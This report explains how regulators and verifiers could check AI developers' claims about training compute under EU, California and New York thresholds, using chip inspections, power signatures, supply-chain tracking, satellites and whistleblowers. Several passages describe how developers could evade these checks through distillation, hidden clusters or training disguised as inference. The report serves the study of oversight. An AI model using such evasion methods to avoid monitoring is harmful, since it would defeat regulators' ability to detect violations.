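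The estimates can differ widely, even for a regulator's own example. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe an unidentified 1-billion-parameter model, "Model H", that took 370,000 hours on H100 chips. Assuming 50% utilisation, the Commission estimates 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The hours match those Meta published for Llama 3.2 1B, which has 1.23 billion parameters and was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens. For that model the first formula gives 6.6 × 10²², a tenth as much. Perhaps utilisation was far below 50%, or many of the hours were spent running the larger models from which Meta distilled it. The Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose above 10²³ FLOP, so whether this model exceeds the threshold depends on the method used.

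### What the limits count

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing that threshold or of learning that it will.

California and New York set the limit at 10²⁶. The California law, in force since January 2026 and reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Neither definition mentions synthetic data or abandoned runs.

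The Commission's guidelines are more detailed. They don't bind a court, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them. The table applies the rules to an invented run and shows each item as a percentage of whichever limit applies.

| Item | Share of limit | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 70% | Counts | Counts |
| Reinforcement learning | 15% | Counts | Counts |
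| Generating private synthetic data | 20% | Counts, including discarded data | Not mentioned |
| Failed experiments | 30% | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a reward model | 5% | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger "teacher" model | 400% | Excluded | Not mentioned |
| Total that clearly counts | | 105% | 85% |

The run exceeds the limit under the EU's rules but not under a literal reading of the American ones. The EU guidelines exclude compute used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. The developer could therefore reduce its EU total to 85% of the limit by publishing its synthetic data, without changing the model.

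Whether some other items count depends on facts found only in the records. The guidelines exclude experiments that helped only through what staff learned from them. This seems to cover an abandoned training run, unless the developer started the final run from its weights, in which case its compute counts. The verifier therefore has to check whether the final run's starting weights were random. The guidelines also exclude the compute used to train a reward model but do not list the compute used to run one. Their general rule, that developers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, suggests that running it counts.

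Compute also accumulates after release. The Commission treats everything a provider builds on one large pretraining run as the same model. If the first version used 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each of three updates used another 8 × 10²³, the third would bring the total to 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the limit.

When another company modifies the model, the Commission's test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and a second, which knows that figure, adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but the first company stayed below the limit and the second added less than a third of the original compute, so apparently neither would owe the extra duties. The American definitions add the original run to later modifications but don't specify whether one company must have done both.

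California may revise its definition. Starting on 1 January 2027, its Department of Technology must recommend updates every year and must consider, among other factors, whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

### A permitted error of 30%

The European Commission lets providers estimate compute by any method, provided that in their best judgement the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Providers must document their assumptions and make a first estimate before the large pretraining run begins. If that estimate is below the limit, they must keep monitoring their compute throughout the model's life.

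A provider that follows this guidance in good faith could report 8.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP when it used as much as 1.04 × 10²⁵. A verifier could be sure that a model is below the limit, even with the largest permitted error, only if the estimate were no more than 7.7 × 10²⁴. Above that, the provider's inputs matter more than its total. The California and New York definitions don't specify a method or a margin of error.

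The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the number format. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit training can therefore reach the limit in about half the chip-hours. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, discusses the same two estimation methods and the case for standardising them.

### Account for the remaining chip-hours

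A correct compute total for one training run doesn't show that the developer did no other runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of everything its chips did. A verifier checks the entries, for instance by re-running some of the jobs, and the developer then shows that too few unverified chip-hours remain for a violation.

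Suppose a developer has 20,000 H100s for 90 days, or 43.2 million chip-hours. At 40% of 16-bit peak, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7.0 million hours, so the verifier has to account for at least 84% of the total to rule one out. If a hidden run could use 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation, the share rises to 92%. A limit of 10²⁶ FLOP is much easier to enforce, because a hidden 8-bit run would need about 35 million hours, and accounting for a fifth of the total would rule it out. A developer could spread a run over several quarters, so the verifier has to carry unverified hours forward from one period to the next.

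### Inspect a random sample of known chips

Checking 92% of a developer's chip-hours one job at a time would be slow. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a scheme based on random inspections. The scheme assumes that the verifier has a complete list of the developer's chips.

1. Software on each chip copies the weights in the chip's memory at random moments, about once every ten days, and logs a fingerprint of the copy.
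2. The developer keeps a training transcript of every run.
3. The verifier picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the logged fingerprints.
4. The developer matches each fingerprint to a declared run. The verifier tests the match by replaying parts of the transcript on a computing cluster that both sides trust.
5. The verifier uses the transcript to check the run's total compute.

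A fingerprint that matches no declared run is evidence of hidden training. The weights are copied at random moments, so the developer cannot swap in weights from a declared run just beforehand.

The chance that one inspection finds evidence is the share of chips in the illegal run multiplied by the chance that a chip in the run logged anything:

q = (chips in the run / all chips) × (1 − e^(−f × T))

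Here f is the number of copies per day and T is the number of days the inspection covers. With f = 0.1 and T = 30, a chip has a 95% chance of logging at least one copy. The number of inspections needed to catch the run with probability p is:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)

Only copies made after a run passes the limit are incriminating, since the developer could claim that any earlier copy came from a run that stopped below it. Shavit therefore does the calculation for a run of twice the limit. If the limit is 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the illegal second half of the run takes 314 H100s a year at full speed. For a developer with 100,000 chips, q is 0.0030, and a 90% chance of detection requires 771 inspections a year. A faster run uses more chips for less time, so the number of inspections needed stays almost the same.

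| Limit (FLOP) | Inspections a year, 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ | 243 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ | Too few chips for a one-year run | 60 | 6,020 |

Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could police a limit of about 10²⁵ FLOP across 10 million chips that are three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency had about 280 inspectors in 2021.

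For runs of at least twice the limit, a test with 90% power and a 1% false positive rate would lower a 20% suspicion to about 2.5% after a clean year. A run only 20% over the limit leaves a fifth as much incriminating work as one at twice the limit, so the same 771 inspections would catch it only about 37% of the time, and a clean year would lower the suspicion to 14%. To catch smaller violations more reliably, the verifier can set the tested limit at half the legal one, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

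Shavit presents the scheme as a design with unsolved problems. Developers already own many chips without the necessary security features. Several companies could also each lend a few chips to a shared run, so the verifier would have to sample all their chips as if one developer owned them, which takes many more inspections. Methods for detecting a forged transcript are also unproven. Chips used for other work, such as climate modelling, would need an exemption, and the guarantee would not cover them.

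### Tell training from inference

An exemption is safer if the verifier can recognise training from outside. The main difficulty is distinguishing it from inference, which means running a finished model for users.

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power drawn by a single Nvidia H200 chip. They recorded 930 five-second traces, at 10 million readings a second, while the chip ran 17 open language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy, including on models it had not learned from. Training stood out mainly because of the step in which the chip updates the model's weights.

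That accuracy was measured on programs that nobody had disguised. Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded 680 traces of training that they had altered in four ways to resemble inference. Even with honest operators, a classifier that mistook 3% of inference traces for training would raise 300 false alarms in one check of 10,000 chips serving users. Repeating the check would remove random errors, but an inference program that resembles training may be misclassified every time.

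A meter on the whole building would be less intrusive than a probe on each chip. During training, thousands of chips calculate and exchange results in step, so their combined power draw rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) presents a detector that follows this rhythm as its frequency drifts, and estimates the burden on an operator of hiding it. The power traces come from a mathematical model of a data centre, so they don't show how well the detector would work on a real one. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) addresses the narrower question of whether the current a chip draws fits the work its operator declared. The related measurements include training hidden inside declared inference, which is probably how a careful operator would cheat.

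Scher and Thiergart expect that classifying workloads by power draw would be difficult against a government that wants to cheat, but more feasible if the verifier can temporarily access the code and record correctly labelled examples. They think limiting network bandwidth is more promising. The verifier would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow one to the outside.

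Inference needs little outside bandwidth because it sends only text. A group that produces 100,000 tokens a second, at 4 bytes each, needs about 3 megabits a second. Training across groups requires exchanging updates to the weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, one uncompressed 16-bit update is 200 gigabytes, which would take about 44 hours to send over a 10-megabit-per-second connection. If the developer could compress the update a hundredfold, sending it would take about 27 minutes, so progress in distributed training weakens this method.

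Verifiers could also use records from the machines. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests putting meters on chips to count clock cycles, and classifying work from measurements at the chip, server or network switch. Shavit's logged fingerprints could also help distinguish training from inference, because a model's weights change only during training.

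None of these methods is enough to check the EU limit, because some computing that looks like inference counts as training. Generating text takes about 2 operations per active weight per token, and training on it takes about 6. If a developer generates ten answers in reinforcement learning and trains on only one of similar length, generation accounts for 20 of every 26 operations, so even a perfect detector would label 77% of the compute as inference. The verifier must also trace the generated text through the developer's files to find out what happened to it.

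### How a powerful model can stay below the limit

A developer can describe one long run as several short ones, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. The EU guidelines count the compute used to produce inherited weights and separately trained models that the developer later merges. Shavit, like Choi and colleagues, would require every run either to start from random weights that the verifier can regenerate from a seed or to be declared as a continuation. Neither rule covers a product that passes work between five separate models, each just under the compute limit.

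Distillation is harder to deal with because the definitions largely permit it. Suppose a developer trains a teacher model with 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The teacher uses 200 billion weights per token, so having it write 1 trillion tokens of private training data takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP. Training a smaller model on that data and other text takes another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the EU's rules, the smaller model's total is 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a third of the limit, although it may have much of the teacher's ability.

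Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that New York's original law applied to any model distilled from a frontier model, and that the legislature removed this clause along with a condition that training cost more than $100 million. The new definition is simpler to apply because a verifier no longer has to prove where a model's training data came from. But it also lets a developer report a smaller model's compute truthfully without revealing that the model depends on a larger one. A verifier should ask for the name and training compute of every teacher model, even where the law doesn't count them.

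More efficient training methods weaken the link between compute and ability even when no developer is evading the limit. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, matching a model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in 2023 would take only 1.25 × 10²⁴ in 2026. A regulator that lowered its limit to keep up would need about eight times as many of Shavit's inspections. Meanwhile, developers with bigger budgets keep crossing the old limit. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU limit within months, and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

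Under the AI Act, a provider whose model exceeds the limit of 10²⁵ FLOP can argue that it does not match the most advanced models, and the Commission can designate a model below the limit if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to theirs. Even a true claim to have stayed under the limit may therefore not settle which duties apply.

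## Search for undeclared chips, sites and runs

A developer can account for every hour of use on its declared chips and still have done the forbidden training on chips it never declared. Nuclear inspectors faced the same problem, and many proposals for verifying AI developers' claims borrow from their methods.

### How nuclear inspectors began to look for what states had not declared

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) at first focused on declared material. A state listed its uranium and plutonium, and inspectors measured, sealed and filmed them to check that none went missing. Their benchmark was the "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for one bomb, which is 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

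Iraq passed inspections of its declared nuclear fuel throughout the 1980s. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that it also had a secret enrichment programme. Part of the programme was at the Tuwaitha research centre, where they had been checking the declared fuel in nearby buildings. An engineer who defected supplied some of the first details. In 1992, samples that inspectors took in North Korea showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted.

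The agency's board approved the Additional Protocol in 1997 to help inspectors find such omissions. A state that accepts the protocol must also declare its uranium mines, factories for centrifuge parts and exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can enter any building on a nuclear site at 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there, and wipe surfaces for microscopic traces of nuclear material. Analysts compare the results with satellite images, trade data, scientific papers and information from other governments.

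If the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) finds no sign of diverted material or undeclared activity in a state, it can draw its "broader conclusion" that all the state's nuclear material remained in peaceful use. In recent years it has done so for a little over 70 states. Because this conclusion rests on finding nothing, its value depends on how likely the search was to detect a violation. Baker and colleagues note that the agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services rather than through its own work.

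Parts of the nuclear inspection system suit AI well. Few factories can make advanced chips, so a verifier can ask them what they shipped and to whom, and combine their answers with short-notice visits and other evidence. But a deleted training run leaves no physical trace like the particles that inspectors can find years after uranium enrichment. The compute needed for a given AI ability also keeps falling, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb barely changes. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that compute requirements fall threefold a year. At that rate, a training run that took 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 2022 would take roughly 1,000 two years later.

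### Follow the chips from the factory

A verifier can use sales records to test whether a developer's list of chips is complete, because the records come from someone other than the developer. The supply chain depends on a few companies. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced processors, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines.

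Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use data from the research group Epoch AI to estimate how many AI chips can be traced through public records. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million untraced. This gives a rough and loose upper bound on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A million chips as fast as an H100, running at 40% of their peak speed, could do 10²⁵ FLOP in seven hours.

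Knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI's map covered sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute in November 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* listed 75 sites in August 2026.

If the claim concerns one company, the verifier can collect invoices for chips sold to that company, its subsidiaries and its data centre landlords, and check that every chip appears in the company's register. These invoices can miss chips that were resold. In December 2025, US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million of restricted Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that would be more than 5,000 chips.

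### Check that the chips are where the register says

Inspectors can test a register by drawing serial numbers at random and asking to see those chips. If a company has registered 100,000 chips and secretly moved 5,000 of them, checking 59 gives inspectors a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. If the company has moved only eight, inspectors would need to check about 31,000 for the same chance.

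Outsiders could also check roughly where a chip is by timing its replies. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a private key, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area, but usually not to a single building. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built optional software that estimates a chip's location from such delays.

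A cheater who extracted a chip's key could put it in another device at the declared site, and that device would respond in the chip's place. Scher and Thiergart think existing chips probably could not protect their keys from a capable state. A chip without an internet connection cannot respond, but its failure to respond would give inspectors a reason to visit.

### Ask the cloud providers

A developer that rents chips will not appear in sales records, so the verifier also needs cloud providers' customer records. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, which would cost $14 million at an assumed $2 an hour. That amount should stand out in the provider's invoices and the developer's accounts.

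A developer could split its order for computing power among several providers or rent through a shell company. Identity checks would make this harder. The US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 that American cloud providers verify their foreign customers and report those that train large models. But Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements, and only two include identity checks by compute providers.

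### Look for the building

Large data centres are hard to hide because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and satellite images show the equipment that removes it. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with the time each cluster, running at 40% of peak speed, would need to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

| H100s | Power | Time to reach 10²⁵ FLOP | What is visible from above |
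|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100–150 MW | 3 days | Very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | 29 days | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | 10 months | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | 8 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find undisguised sites of 10,000 H100s or more, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They base this figure mainly on an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer, which found every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Four misses are too few to establish the limit precisely, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. Even so, a cluster of 10,000 H100s could take just a month to complete a training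 run large enough to be regulated by the EU.

Epoch AI supplements images with building permits and drone footage, but says it may still be unclear who owns the chips and who uses the data centre.

Electricity records can help outsiders find large undeclared sites, but are much less useful for small ones. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW day and night, while demand from most commercial buildings falls overnight. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States, and an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW. Constant high demand is therefore a reason to inspect a site, but not proof that it trains AI. A site drawing only 0.1 MW is hard to pick out from millions of mid-size commercial customers.

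A developer that tries to hide can conceal more than these figures suggest. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out concealed sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they think the upper end would be difficult. Such a site could be underground or inside a factory that already uses a lot of power.

The seabed is a less likely hiding place. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers a cluster of 100,000 H100s in sealed underwater capsules. Power and cooling would be manageable, and satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. Repairs are the main obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, training was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would stop about every half hour, and technicians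 could not reach it. Construction would also attract attention, because perhaps only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the power cables, and commercial ships broadcast their positions.

Spreading the chips out may be a better way to hide them. In 2025 the research institute MIRI proposed a treaty under which owners would register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) describes how a developer could get around this rule by linking thousands of smaller clusters over the internet. MIRI therefore added a limit on memory. According to its simulations, this would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. MIRI argues that such a network would need tens of thousands of sites, and that some technician would report it.

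That argument is weaker for smaller runs. To reach 10²⁵ FLOP within a year, a developer would need only about 800 H100s, or 50 groups of 16. If slow connections halved their speed, it would need 100 groups, which a few trusted technicians could look after.

### Inspections, interviews and intelligence

An inspector inside a suspect building can usually determine whether it contains AI chips, whatever the size of the cluster. Choosing the right building and getting in are harder. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. But Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, points out that no state has ever used this power. Scher also suggests searching files and computers under warrants, since researchers benefit from writing down their experiments and so tend to leave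 records.

Interviews can reveal activity of any size if the interviewer reaches someone who knows about it. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), notes that a data centre involves hardware vendors and cooling technicians. An interviewer can question them separately and look for contradictions. Well-prepared staff may still lie convincingly, and lie detectors are not reliable enough to establish whether they did.

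Scher proposes that organisations have five or more employees in different divisions regularly submit statements that no forbidden research is under way. A developer could use such statements to support a claim that it did not do something. To hide a violation, it would then have to deceive or recruit everyone who signed, and each of them could become a witness against it.

Intelligence agencies can intercept messages, follow payments and recruit informants without the developer's cooperation. Police or intelligence officers can also pose as sellers of unregistered chips. These methods might expose a state's secret project, but a publisher or a benchmark's creators are very unlikely to have access to them. An agency may refuse to publish its evidence, so outsiders would have to trust its conclusion.

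### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues group the main methods into six layers. They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could by itself check compliance with rules on large-scale AI, and that several together would provide backup.

| Layer | How it would deal with hidden clusters | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Chips refuse to run unapproved work | Needs much more secure chips |
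| Network taps that record data passing between chips | Combined with tamper-proof servers that refuse unapproved work | Needs development |
| Sensors that measure power and other physical signals | Combined with tracking of each chip from factory to destruction | Needs development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report them | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Staff reveal them, perhaps unintentionally | Could start soon |
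| National intelligence | Agencies search for them | Already in use |

The six layers are less independent than they appear when the target is a hidden cluster. Taps and sensors only monitor buildings where someone has installed them. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that chips that refuse unapproved work help only if the verifier has found the factories and the older chips without that feature. If chip tracking failed, several layers could therefore fail together, and the verifier would depend mostly on people. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images only as a supplement because a careful developer could evade them.

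*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting network taps on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would record fingerprints of all the data that passed, and an auditor could later demand the original data and check it against the fingerprints. A developer that secretly trained a model at a declared site would then struggle to send it out over those cables, though someone could still carry it out on a drive. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* estimates the upfront cost of tapping traffic inside a data centre at 0.2–1.5% of the centre's total cost.

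Scher and Thiergart's 2024 study gives rough times for putting individual measures in place:

| Measure | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors who count chips and check their identities | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images and tracking of key specialists | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances and perimeters | Under 2 years |
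| Location checks based on response times | 2–4 years |
| Tamper-evident chips or packaging | 1–5 years |
| A secure monitoring processor fitted beside each chip | 1–2 years to develop, then about a year to produce and install |

These times assume strong political support. Scher and Thiergart would focus on tracking chips rather than finding buildings, because a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips and link it to others. They think searching for buildings might work if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered.

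### A run too small to see

All these estimates are for large projects. Fine-tuning a model with 70 billion weights on a 500-question test, with 1,000 tokens per question and ten passes, takes 2.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the rule of 6 operations per weight per token. One server with eight H100s would finish in about 11 minutes. A frontier run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses almost 50 million times as much compute and would take 10,000 H100s nearly ten months.

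The developer could use a server it already has for those 11 minutes, so it would not need a secret site. Even a separate server would be very hard to find. Scher knows of no method that could reliably locate every cluster of about eight H100s. Scher also cites research showing that developers needed no more than that to create around half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3.

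Baker and colleagues set their limit much higher, at thousands of chips running for months. They say their methods could check a rule covering 90% of a frontier model's training data but not necessarily one covering 100%, because a developer could break the stricter rule with very little compute. A claim never to have trained on a particular book or test amounts to a rule of the stricter kind.

### Why insiders matter most for small acts

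Outsiders may learn of a small violation only from an engineer who saw the job run or a colleague who asked why a score had jumped. Yann LeCun's remark about how Meta obtained its Llama 4 scores was an inside account of this kind. Tips also narrow the search. If an employee names a date and a server, an auditor can check one log instead of sampling millions of records.

The absence of tips is much weaker evidence. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. Suppose each person who knows about a violation has an independent 1% chance of reporting it. If 287 people know, the chance of at least one report is 94%, and hearing nothing would lower an initial 20% estimate that a violation occurred to 1.4%. If only three people know, the chance of a report is 3%, and hearing nothing would lower the estimate only to 19.5%.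 The 1% is invented, and colleagues who share the same loyalties or fears will tend to stay silent together. As AI takes over more of the work, fewer people may know about a violation.

The law can raise that 1%. California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who report a serious danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, and large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. But the act protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it would probably not protect an engineer who reports that the company trained on a benchmark. California's general whistleblower law covers any employee who reasonably believes they are reporting a legal violation, so the engineer would be safer reporting a false statement to customers than the training itself.

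The EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026. It protects contractors, former staff and job applicants as well as employees, and lets them go straight to a regulator. If an employer acts against someone who made a report, it must prove that it had another reason. The AI Office opened an anonymous reporting channel in November 2025. The directive would cover a report that a company had falsified its training data summary, but breaking a voluntary promise not to grade chains of thought might not violate the Act.

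The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025, proposed federal protection for both employees and contractors. Evidence of a training violation is often a trade secret, but federal law already lets people disclose trade secrets in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

Protection from dismissal may not be enough for an employee whose savings are in company shares. Scher suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An employee might already qualify if the developer had lied to investors about its training.
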